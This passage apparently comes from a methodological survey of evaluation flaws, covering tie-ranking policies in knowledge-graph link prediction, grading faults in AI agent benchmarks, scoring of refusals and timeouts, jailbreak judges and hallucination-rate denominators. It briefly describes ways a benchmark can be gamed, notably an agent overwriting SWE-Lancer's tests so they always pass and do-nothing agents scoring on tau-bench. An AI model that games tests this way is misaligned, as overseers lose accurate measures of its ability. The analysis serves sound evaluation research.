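| Adjusted score (DR-RA) | 0.9257 | 0.9256 | 0.8419 |

Random sampling hardly changed the AUC, although it greatly inflates Hits@10 and the MRR. The AUC is an average over pairs, so a random sample of pairs gives the same result on average, while a rank depends on how many wrong answers are in the list. Matching the degrees made a large difference. Zhang and Zhao had adjusted seven existing scores, and all seven improved on the standard test, by 0.0011 to 0.0094. On the degree-matched test, six of the seven adjusted scores did worse than the originals. They published this result even though it counted against their own method, an exception to the premise that people seldom check a convention that favours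 them.

Tests on knowledge graphs have a similar imbalance. Well-connected entities appear more often in randomly chosen test triples, while each entity appears only once in the full list of candidates. This probably helped Toutanova and Chen's frequencies-only model come so close to DistMult on FB15k-237. Neither Aiyappa and colleagues nor Zhang and Zhao tested graphs with labelled relations, so their figures do not measure how much of a knowledge-graph score comes from popularity.

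## How tied scores are ranked

When other candidates score exactly the same as the true answer, the evaluation program needs a tie policy, which is a rule for where to rank the true answer among them. Most link-prediction models produce so few ties that the policy hardly matters, but for one published model it more than tripled the MRR.

### Tie policies

Let a be the number of wrong candidates that score better than the true answer, and b the number of candidates that share its score, counting the true answer. In the example below, three candidates score better and four others tie with the true answer.

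| Policy | Rank | Example (a = 3, b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | a + 1 | 4 |
| Pessimistic | a + b | 8 |
| Realistic | a + (b + 1)/2 | 6 |
| Random | Drawn evenly from a + 1 to a + b | 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8 |

Many programs have no deliberate policy for ties. They sort the candidates and use the true answer's position in the sorted list as its rank. Berrendorf and colleagues call this rank non-deterministic because it depends on the sorting algorithm and the candidates' input order. Some algorithms keep tied candidates in their original order. If the program also puts the true answer first in the list before sorting, it unintentionally produces the optimistic rank.

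### A model that gives every entity the same score

A null model shows how well a program can score under each policy without doing any work. Suppose it gives all 14,541 entities in FB15k-237 a score of 0 for every question. If we ignore filtering, a is 0 and b is 14,541.

| Policy | Mean rank | MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Pessimistic | 14,541 | 0.00007 | 0% |
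| Realistic | 7,271 | 0.00014 | 0% |
| Random (expected) | 7,271 | 0.00070 | 0.07% |

With the optimistic policy, the program gets a perfect score without learning anything. The pessimistic policy prevents this but is too harsh. If a model narrows the answer down to two candidates with equal scores, the policy treats the model as if it had scored the wrong one higher.

The realistic and random policies are both fair, and they agree on the mean rank, but their MRRs differ by a factor of five. The realistic MRR is simply 1/7,271. Random placement sometimes puts the true answer near the top, where 1/rank is large, so its expected MRR is higher:

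(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14,541) / 14,541 ≈ 0.0007

Both numbers are close to zero here, but they can differ meaningfully when a smaller tie occurs near the top of the list. If the true answer shares first place with 18 other candidates, its realistic rank is 10, which earns full credit in Hits@10. With one more tied candidate, the rank is 10.5, which earns none. Random placement would put the true answer in the top ten 53% of the time with 18 other tied candidates and 50% of the time with 19.

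A program can avoid both this jump and the luck of the draw by averaging over all b positions. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, give the formula for Hits@k on a single question:

max(0, min(b, k − a)) / b

For the MRR, the same averaging gives (1/b) × (1/(a + 1) + … + 1/(a + b)). Berrendorf and colleagues preferred the realistic rank to the random one because random ranks are not always reproducible. The exact average is reproducible and still describes what a user who picks at random among tied candidates would get.

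### ConvKB and CapsE

*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth et al., 2019) found that the optimistic policy had inflated the scores of real models. The researchers had become suspicious because several new neural networks beat ConvE by a wide margin on one dataset but not on the other.

| Published MRR compared with ConvE's | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| RotatE | +4.0% | +10.6% |
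| TuckER | +10.2% | +9.3% |
| ConvKB | +21.8% | −42.3% |
| TransGate | +24.3% | −4.9% |
| KBAT | +59.4% | +2.3% |
| CapsE | +60.9% | −3.4% |

A method may suit one kind of graph better than another, so an uneven pattern like this doesn't prove a fault. Sun and colleagues therefore looked at the scores themselves. For one FB15k-237 question, ConvKB gave 8,520 wrong answers, more than half of the entities, exactly the same score as the true one. Over the whole test set, the average number of wrong answers per question that tied with the true one was 125 for ConvKB, 197 for CapsE and about 0.002 for ConvE.

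The ties came from the ReLU, a common neural network component that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ConvKB lays the three vectors of a triple side by side, runs small filters over them, applies the ReLU and combines the results into one score. Because every negative filter output becomes zero, however negative it was, two quite different triples can both end up as long strings of zeros and get the same score. On true triples in FB15k-237, 87.3% of ConvKB's units and 92.2% of CapsE's output zero, compared with about 41.1% of ConvE's.

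Sun and colleagues then re-ran the models with the published code and settings, changing only where they placed the true triple among triples with the same score. They repeated the random placement five times, and the results showed almost no variation between runs.

| MRR on FB15k-237 | Published | Optimistic | Random | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuckER | 0.358 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.353 |
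| RotatE | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.407 | 0.243 | 0.130 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.511 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

ConvKB fell from a published 0.396 to 0.243, and CapsE from 0.523 to 0.150. Both had appeared to beat the other three models in the table but ended up behind them. For each model, the last three columns score the same trained version, so the difference between the optimistic and random scores measures only the effect of how ties are ranked, which is 0.164 for ConvKB and 0.361 for CapsE.

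The mean ranks provide a check on the count of ties. For any question, the pessimistic rank minus the optimistic rank is the number of wrong answers tied with the true one. CapsE's mean rank was 305 with the optimistic policy and 502 with the pessimistic one. The difference of 197 is exactly the average number of ties that Sun and colleagues counted. For ConvKB the difference is 127, close to their 125. These ties involve only about 1% of the entities, so they must often be near the top of the list to affect the MRR this much.

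### KBAT

KBAT's MRR fell from 0.518 to 0.157, as large a drop as CapsE's, but for a different reason. It was 0.157 under all three policies, so ties had no visible effect. Sun and colleagues found that test triples had leaked into KBAT's negative sampling, the step that makes false triples for training, and fixed the leak before the re-run.

They do not describe the bug in detail. Such a leak can happen, for example, when the program checks the false triples it generates against the test set and discards any matches. Training then lowers the scores of wrong answers but never those of the test answers, so the model can learn which answers were left out. The effect also differed greatly between datasets. On WN18RR, KBAT's MRR fell only from 0.440 to 0.412.

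A tie audit alone would have missed this fault, because it compares policies on a model that has already trained on leaked information.

### The ConvKB author's reply

In a GitHub discussion titled *a problem in the eval.py*, a user pointed out that ConvKB's evaluation script ranked every entity first if they all had the same score. Dai Quoc Nguyen, the ConvKB paper's first author, defended the model, arguing that triples with equal scores should have equal ranks and explaining that an early version of the script had added copies of the true triple to fill up a batch. A critic answered that the public script listed each entity only once, and that a model giving every triple a score of 0 would do best on it.

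After a leading conference accepted the paper by Sun and colleagues, Nguyen called it unfair for not saying that the problem occurred "only" on FB15k-237. Nguyen also said that the script was not at fault and that a new version of ConvKB, written in PyTorch instead of TensorFlow, did not have the problem.

The claim about FB15k-237 is wrong about the ties but may be right about the MRR. In the WN18RR results in Sun and colleagues' appendix, ConvKB's mean rank was 1,696 with the optimistic policy, 3,433 with random placement and 5,168 with the pessimistic policy. This means that about 3,470 wrong answers tied with the true one on average, far more than on FB15k-237. Yet the MRR was 0.251 with the optimistic policy and 0.249 with random placement. If those two figures are right, most of the ties were so far down the list that they barely changed 1/rank.

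There is some reason to doubt these MRR figures. The same results give a pessimistic MRR of 0.164, and the three figures can't all be correct. An MRR averaged over random placements can't exceed the midpoint between its best and worst values, which is about 0.208 here, but the reported average is higher. The mean ranks are consistent, because 3,433 is almost exactly halfway between the best and worst values. It is therefore safe to say that ConvKB had many ties on WN18RR, but less safe to say how little they helped it.

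Nguyen's argument about the script is stronger than the critics allowed, because the ties did come from ConvKB itself. ConvE's score would have been the same under any tie-breaking policy. But a script that gives the null model a perfect score is faulty even if nobody runs that model, and this script gave ConvKB credit for its ties.

ConvKB does better in the PyTorch version, with an MRR of 0.302 on FB15k-237 compared with the 0.243 that Sun and colleagues found. That is still below ConvE's 0.324, whereas the original paper's result had put ConvKB 21.8% ahead. The PyTorch version also runs on OpenKE, a toolkit whose ranking code Berrendorf and colleagues class as optimistic, so any remaining ties would still count in ConvKB's favour. AmpliGraph's *Performance*, a results page for another software library, gives ConvKB an MRR of 0.23 on FB15k-237, also below ConvE's 0.324, but doesn't state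 the tie policy.

Nguyen also cited a 2019 paper that had good results using ConvKB as the final stage of a larger model. That paper is evidently the one on KBAT, whose result on FB15k-237 was no longer good once the leak was removed.

### Policies in papers and in code

Papers seldom state how they rank tied scores, so Berrendorf and colleagues read the evaluation code of 27 published methods and toolkits for link prediction and entity alignment.

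| Policy in the code | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 8 | ComplEx, SimplE, OpenKE |
| Pessimistic | 2 | R-GCN, ComplEx-N3 |
| Realistic | 3 | RSN, RE-Net |
| Whatever the sort produces | 14 | ConvE, TuckER, HolE |

ComplEx and its later version ComplEx-N3 have tie policies at opposite extremes. This probably did no harm, since models of this type compute scores from products of many decimal numbers, and such scores are rarely exactly equal. The lack of consequences also explains how so many different policies could coexist unnoticed.

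The ConvE paper and its code handle ties differently. The paper's formula counts only candidates that score strictly better than the correct answer, which makes it optimistic. The code sorts the candidates instead, and Sun and colleagues describe ConvE's policy as similar to random placement. ConvE had only about 0.002 ties per question, so the difference did not affect its results, but it did affect researchers who applied the paper's formula to a different kind of model.

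Dumančić, García-Durán and Niepert (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Distributional and Symbolic Paradigms for Relational Learning*, did just that. They compared embedding models with TILDE, a program that learns logical rules, and used each rule's success rate on the training data as its score. Every candidate that satisfies the same rule then gets the same score. Some of TILDE's rules were much worse, because they had this form:

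X has relation A to Y if X has relation B to some Z, and Z has relation C to some W.

Y does not appear in the condition. If X meets the condition, the rule accepts every entity in the graph as Y, so it behaves like the null model on that question. The optimistic formula then ranks the true answer first, unless a better rule has given another candidate a higher score.

Three researchers at the University of Mannheim helped find the mistake. Dumančić and colleagues then published a corrected version that uses the realistic rank and leaves out rules of this kind. The Hits@10 of TILDE, the rule learner, is now 28% on FB15k-237, compared with 50.1% for ConvE, and 16% on WN18RR, compared with 52%. Dumančić and colleagues now conclude in the text that TILDE falls behind the embedding models, but the caption of the corrected table still has the old conclusion that TILDE scores higher.

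Rule learners are especially prone to this error because they produce few distinct scores. When *SAFRAN* (2021) compared rule-based and embedding models, it marked the published results of two other rule learners, DRUM and Neural LP, as optimistic and not directly comparable with the rest. It didn't show how far those results would fall without optimistic ranking.

### The same fault in recommender systems

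Researchers test recommender systems, which suggest products or films, in much the same way as link-prediction models. They hide one item that a user chose, mix it with items the user did not choose, and check how highly the system ranks it. Two papers from 2026 report that programs put the hidden item first in the list and then used a sort that ranks it above items with the same score.

Guo and colleagues tested several simple scores on 30,000 lists of Amazon beauty products, each with one hidden item and 30 others. One score measured how well a product matched the user's history on only three yes-or-no attributes: fragrance-free, cruelty-free and sulfate-free. It produced ties in every list, and the researchers compared it with a score that produced ties in only 0.39% of lists. Their main measure, NDCG@10, is 1/log₂(rank + 1) if the hidden item is in the top ten and 0 otherwise.

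| NDCG@10 | Hidden item first in a tie | Order independent of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Three-attribute score | 0.8474 | 0.1702 |
| Score with few ties | 0.1689 | 0.1685 |

The three-attribute score had looked five times as good as the other score, but the two turned out to be about equal. Averaging exactly over the tied positions gave it an NDCG@10 of 0.1693, close to the average of 0.1694 from 100 random orders. This is only slightly better than guessing, since random placement has an expected NDCG@10 of 0.1466 if all 31 items tie.

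Ma and Cheng (2026), in *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?*, found tied scores in systems that recommend items to groups of people. Several recent systems pass each score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, before comparing scores in training. A sigmoid preserves the order of the scores in exact arithmetic, but computers round, so in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic scores of 20 and 40 both become exactly 1. Ma and Cheng say the sigmoid may have helped training, and they suggest another way to get most of that benefit without the ties.

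The same predictions were scored twice, with the hidden item placed first and then last among the items tied with it. The share of tests in which a system called DHMAE ranked the hidden item first fell from 97.17% to zero. For another system, AlignGroup, it fell from 78.90% to 0.28%. The lower figures are worst cases, so the fair scores lie somewhere in between, but with a gap this wide, the original result is almost no evidence of how well the system performs. Although a sigmoid and a ReLU are different functions, the same evaluation fault rewarded models in both fields for discarding information about their candidates.

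### Adjusting for chance

A fair tie policy still leaves a score that depends on the number of candidates. Berrendorf and colleagues proposed the adjusted mean rank index, or AMRI, to correct for this. It compares the mean rank MR with its expected value E when the order is random:

AMRI = 1 − (MR − 1) / E[MR − 1]

If question i has Nᵢ candidates and the true answer has rank rᵢ, this works out as

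AMRI = 1 − 2 Σ(rᵢ − 1) / Σ(Nᵢ − 1)

The last step of the equation in their paper omits the leading "1 −" and has Nᵢ where Nᵢ − 1 should be. As printed, it would give a perfect model 0 instead of 1. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) confirm the version with "1 −" in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*. In that version, a model that always ranks the true answer last gets −1, and the null model gets 0 with the realistic policy. With the optimistic policy, the null model still gets 1, the same as a perfect model, so ties must be treated fairly even when the metric is adjusted for chance.

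The index makes it easier to compare datasets. ConvE's AMRI is 96.6% on FB15k-237 and 78.4% on WN18RR, so the larger number of entities in WN18RR doesn't fully explain ConvE's much worse mean rank there. But like the mean rank, the AMRI is sensitive to a few very bad answers. On FB15k, the inverse model that Dettmers and colleagues tested had about the same MRR as ConvE but a far worse mean rank. If we ignore filtering, the AMRI would be about 67% for the inverse model and 99% for ConvE. That difference matters little to someone who reads only the first few answers.

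Hoyt and colleagues therefore adjusted the MRR and Hits@k as well. If M is the measure and E[M] its expected value for random ranks, the adjusted value is

(M − E[M]) / (1 − E[M])

For Hits@k, the expected score from random guessing, E[M], is k/N, where N is the number of candidate entities. On FB15k-237, random guessing has an expected Hits@10 of only 0.07%, so the adjustment changes almost nothing. On Nations, which has 14 entities, the expected Hits@10 is 71% and the expected MRR is 0.23. The model TuckER had a higher MRR on Nations than on WN18RR before adjustment, but a lower one after it.

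The formula ln N / (N − 1) approximates the expected MRR by treating ranks as continuous. It gives 0.00066 for FB15k-237, which is close enough to the exact value of 0.00070. For Nations, it gives 0.203 instead of 0.232, which makes adjusted scores there somewhat too high.

The adjusted MRR can also be misleading when it is computed from the realistic rank. On Nations, the null model's realistic rank is 7.5 for every question, so its MRR is 0.133. Adjusting this with the exact expected value gives −0.13, which makes a model that scores all candidates equally look worse than random guessing. Averaging 1/rank over the tied positions instead gives an adjusted MRR of exactly 0.

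## Credit for empty, refused or ambiguous answers

Link-prediction programs need a tie policy because a model sometimes gives several answers the same score. Graders of current AI models face a similar problem with outputs that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong, such as an empty reply, a refusal, a crashed run or an answer missing from the key. Every grader has a default rule for these outputs, even if nobody chose it. An empty reply can help or hurt a model's result, depending on the test.

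| Test | Usual treatment of an empty reply |
|---|---|
| Customer-service task where the right action is to change nothing | Success |
| Harmful request that the model should turn down | Safe behaviour |
| Dangerous-capability task | Failure, so the model looks less able |
| Factual question with a penalty for wrong answers | No gain and no loss |

### Agents that do nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In seven of them, an agent could pass without having the ability the benchmark was meant to test, or fail despite having it. Seven had grading faults, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

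τ-bench is the clearest case. In it, an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and has to follow the company's rules. The grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct state and, for some tasks, checks the agent's replies for required text. In 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses the request, which leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing also passes the database check.

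An agent that does nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%. The do-nothing agent's score stays at 38% even if the benchmark requires success on several attempts in a row. Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that prints the entire database. It scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because a few more tasks accept any reply that contains a particular piece of database text.

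Zhu and colleagues describe the first flaw as overstating performance by 38%. That is right for the do-nothing agent but is the maximum for any other, because an agent that correctly turns down a refund has earned its point, and one that wrongly grants it gets none. The GPT-4o agent's 35% could mean that it solved anywhere from none of the possible tasks, if all its passes came from impossible ones, to 56% of them (0.35/0.62), if it failed every impossible one. Separate scores for the two groups would show how many possible tasks it solved.

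KernelBench, which asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors, can give credit to a program that ignores its input, much as a link-prediction test can give credit to a model that scores every entity the same. Its grader runs each program on random inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. One test uses the function ReLU(x − 2), which is zero for any x up to 2. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, a program that always returns zero will pass.

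A model that never replied would usually get a perfect score on a safety test made up only of harmful requests. Pairing the test with harmless requests, which the model should answer, exposes this.

### Answer keys that are too loose or too narrow

An answer key is too loose if it accepts wrong answers and too narrow if it rejects right ones. Raw ranking in link prediction has a narrow key, because it treats every right answer but one as a mistake. Zhu and colleagues measured or collected errors in both directions:

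| Benchmark | Fault in the grading | Reported effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Accepts a command that may never have run | 32.5 points too high |
| KernelBench | Tries too few kinds of input | 31 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tests miss some cases | About 2% too high |
| Mathematics problems | Expects an answer format that the question does not state | 5.3% too low |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Relies on web pages that have since changed | 28 points too low |

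CVE-Bench is the closest of these to a dangerous-capability evaluation, since it tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader searched the database's log for a particular command. The command could appear in the log even if the database hadn't executed it, so agents passed without completing the attack. Another check recorded a success whenever anything contacted a certain server, which agents could reach directly without attacking the application. Zhu and colleagues suspected a problem because agents consistently passed this check in trial runs. Blocking the direct route lowered success rates by 10%. Both faults would make agents seem better at hacking than they are.

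The fault in SWE-bench Verified is smaller but changed the ranking. In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing values in two columns of data. The test removed the same rows from both columns. An AI-written repair that cleaned each column separately passed, although it crashes whenever one column has more missing values than the other. Wrong repairs could pass on about 5% of the tasks, which was enough to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect. OpenAI's audit found that other tests in the benchmark are too strict, so the two kinds of error partly cancel in the average but not for any particular model.

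Grading by software tests fails if an agent can edit the tests. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone could overwrite the contents without the password. An agent that replaced the tests with ones that always pass would score 100% without doing the work.

OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary desktop software, has the opposite fault of underestimating them. Of its 46 tasks in the Chrome browser, 13 no longer worked because the websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. Zhu and colleagues report that this lowered the score of an agent called UI-TARS by 28 points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the broken tasks could lower the score by that much only if UI-TARS would otherwise have completed all 13.

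Knowing how often a key is wrong does not reveal which way to correct the score. BIRD asks models to turn questions into database queries, and a check of about 500 tasks found errors in 11.65% of its reference queries. In an example of good reporting, Zhu and colleagues treat this as the share e of verdicts that are wrong, among passes and failures alike, and replace the measured score p₀ with

e + (1 − 2e)p₀

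This lowers the leading system from 74.9% to about 69%. But a faulty reference query seems more likely to fail a correct answer than to pass a wrong one, because a wrong answer passes only if it matches the faulty result. If the faulty queries failed every answer, the true score would be p₀/(1 − e), or about 85%. The true score depends on how often models repeat the annotators' mistakes, which someone would have to check by hand.

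### Refusals, timeouts and crashed runs

When a run ends without an answer, testers can count it as a failure or leave it out. Suppose a model attempts 100 dangerous tasks, completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 60% if they are left out.

| Treatment of the 50 refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 30% |
| Leave them out | 60% |
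| Assume the model could have done them all | 80% |

Leaving out the refusals assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused tasks as on the rest. That may be wrong, because models may refuse the most obviously harmful tasks, which could be harder or easier than average. So the counts alone show only that the model can complete between 30% and 80% of the tasks under these test conditions. If a company's policy requires extra safeguards at 50%, whether the model gets them depends on how refusals are scored.

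Counting a refusal as inability understates danger, because a user may get around the safeguards, or somebody may steal the model's weights and retrain it to comply. Testing a helpful-only version of the model avoids most of this problem. The same refusals count as safe behaviour on a safety test, but a developer who also reports them as inability on a capability test is making a claim that the refusals don't support.

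How to score an interrupted run depends on what interrupted it. In AISI's Zero Energy test, counting GPT-6 Astra's one interrupted run as a failure would lower the result from 100% to 92%. Leaving it out is fair if the interruption had nothing to do with what the model was doing. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, limits on how many requests a site would accept prevented agents from completing tasks. Counting those runs as failures makes the agents look less able. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark detect interruptions in outside services and stop the evaluation, so that users know about them.

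Timeouts are harder to treat fairly because difficult tasks take longer. Suppose an agent solves 54 of 60 easy tasks and fails the other 6. Of 40 hard tasks, it solves 4, fails 12 and runs out of time on 24. Its score is 58% if timeouts count as failures and 76% if the tester drops them, because the dropped tasks are all hard. Counting timeouts as failures is usually better, but then the score also depends on the time limit and the speed of the computer. Zhu and colleagues warn that the fixed time limits in SWE-Lancer could produce different results on a slow system. In a dangerous-capability test, a short limit also misses what the model could do for an attacker willing to wait.

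### Models as graders

A simple program can't grade the answers to many tests, so testers use another AI model as the judge. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge accepted it. The judge also accepted empty replies to questions that have no answer. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's grading faults raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

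Judges matter most in tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the judge rules that the attack worked. This rate depends heavily on the judge's rubric. If a model refuses 40 of 100 requests, gives vague or useless replies to 35 and gives real help with 25, the rate is 60% when anything except a refusal counts and 25% when only real help counts. The 60% figure measures the model's willingness to help, while the 25% figure also depends on its skill.

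StrongREJECT, a benchmark Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was an early response to this problem. Its grader checks whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing the reply is, so a reply that agrees to help but contains nothing useful gets a low score.

A good rubric does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the judge may make more mistakes with one model's replies than with another's. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work this out for a single attempt per request. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

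TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their example, two models are equally safe and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet one appears clearly worse. The two error rates in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Real successes recognized (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Other replies wrongly counted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
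| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Using the same judge for both models is therefore not enough, even if it is equally accurate on both. Testers can have humans label a sample of each model's replies, use the labels to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR for that model, and calculate the true rate as (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). This gives 50% for both models in the table.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that real judges make uneven errors. One group noticed that its judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another group's judge flagged replies as harmful when they contained only a marker for an unknown word or the end of the text, accidentally reversing the usual default of counting empty replies as safe. The group filtered these replies out. Without that filter, any attack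 that confused a model into producing nothing would have looked effective.

The requests themselves can also be ambiguous. In one large study, between 31% and 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests succeeded without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy and answering two would not. The other seven were borderline. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a worse safety score than one that refuses everything.

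### The denominator of a hallucination rate

Even after a grader has classified every reply, the score depends on which replies go into the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions built by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Models get no search tools and are told to answer only when confident. A model grader puts each reply into one of four classes. If the reference answer is 24.8, a reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model says it doesn't know, the reply is "not attempted".

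With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a unattempted answers, the firm reports three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers, so it shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It does not show how often the model is wrong overall. Two invented models, each asked 100 questions, bring out the difference:

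| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 12 | 20 |
| Declined | 8 | 40 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 12% | 20% |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 13% | 33% |
| Index | 68 | 20 |

Model A has nearly twice the hallucination rate but gives fewer wrong answers. The hallucination rate helps in judging whether a model recognizes the limits of its knowledge, but the share of attempts that are wrong is more useful to somebody who will act on the model's answers.

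How a test scores declined questions also affects when guessing raises a model's expected score. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the index that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the labs that train them, for attempting every question. Under the index, a guess with probability q of being right changes the expected score by q − (1 − q), so guessing helps only if q is above one half. If the penalty for a wrong answer were nine points instead of one, guessing would help only if q were above 0.9. The size of the penalty therefore reflects a judgment about how bad errors are, and one point may be too lenient for medical or legal questions.

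A null model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Its index would also be 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models at the launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that no real model attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. In September 2026, however, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%. It is a very small model, so a rate that low is weak evidence of how much a model knows.

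Hallucination rates differed widely among the leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra still had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. The firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

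The index is the accuracy minus the percentage of all questions answered wrongly, so for three models the missing figures can be calculated from the published ones. The figures marked "about" come from this calculation.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 59% | About 65% | 68% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% | About 69% |
| Wrong answers, of all questions | About 5% | About 17% | About 22% |
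| Index | 54 | 48 | 46 |

Here the hallucination rate and the share of wrong answers rank the models in the same order, unlike in the invented example, but the gaps differ in size. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate is about 58 points higher than Carbon's, while its share of wrong answers is about 17 points higher. Fable 5.1 also answers more questions correctly than either of the others.

Comparisons over time also need care. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October it released version 1.1 of the benchmark, which removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' index scores fell although the models had not changed. The hallucination rate should be less sensitive to this change because its denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. The rise from 51% for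 GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may therefore be mostly real, but GPT-6 Astra had probably missed some of the deleted questions.

Writers can easily misstate the denominator of a hallucination rate. A newsletter article, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, defined the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers, and reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

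A developer's own hallucination rate may use a different test and definition. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI later changed. The 4.2% does not contradict the 51% from Artificial Analysis, but nobody can convert one into the other without the questions and the counts of right, wrong and declined answers behind each.

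## Unequal tuning of baselines and of tested models

A comparison between two models also depends on how carefully each was tuned. Researchers who propose a new link-prediction model adjust its settings until it does well, but they often copy older models' scores from earlier papers. An older model may then score lower only because nobody tuned it as carefully.

### DistMult, tuned four times

DistMult, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2015, is one of the simplest embedding models, and its published score on FB15k was poor. Toutanova and Chen got a much better score that same year by training it differently, and Trouillon and colleagues, who proposed ComplEx, improved on that. In *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017), Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst then tuned DistMult more thoroughly than anyone before them.

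| Who trained DistMult | Hits@10 on FB15k | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 57.7% | 0.35 |
| Toutanova and Chen | 79.7% | 0.555 |
| Trouillon and colleagues | 82.4% | 0.654 |
| Kadlec and colleagues | 89.3% | 0.798 |

The scoring function is the same in every row. Kadlec and colleagues varied the length of the vectors, the number of false triples per true one, and the batch size, which is the number of training examples the program processes before each adjustment. Raising the batch size from 16 to 2,048 alone increased Hits@10 by 14.2 points. The final model took about four hours to train on one ordinary graphics card, so earlier researchers could have trained it.

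By Kadlec and colleagues' count, the tuned model beat 27 of 29 published models on Hits@10. The 29 include the three earlier runs of DistMult. On FB15k, only IRN scored higher, at 92.7%. They concluded that recent progress might have come more from tuning and training methods than from new designs. The result is less striking on MRR, because Toutanova and Chen's model of links and frequencies, at 0.822, still beat a single DistMult model.

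All of this took place on FB15k, two years after Toutanova and Chen had reported its leaked answers. Kadlec and colleagues quote scores from that very paper but do not discuss the leak, so their re-run corrected one fault and kept another. DistMult is also well suited to exploiting this leak. Its score for a triple is

s(h, r, t) = Σ hᵢrᵢtᵢ

and swapping h and t leaves the sum unchanged. If two inverse relations have the same vector, every training triple with one relation gives an equally high score to the mirrored triple with the other. Some of the 31.6 points gained since 2015 may therefore come from better use of leaked answers.

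The same symmetry hurts DistMult when the direction of a relation matters. On WN18 its Hits@10 of 94.6% was close to the best, but its MRR was only 0.797, against 0.941 for ComplEx. Kadlec and colleagues point this out, and add that they tried far fewer settings on WN18 than on FB15k.

### A wider search on cleaned data

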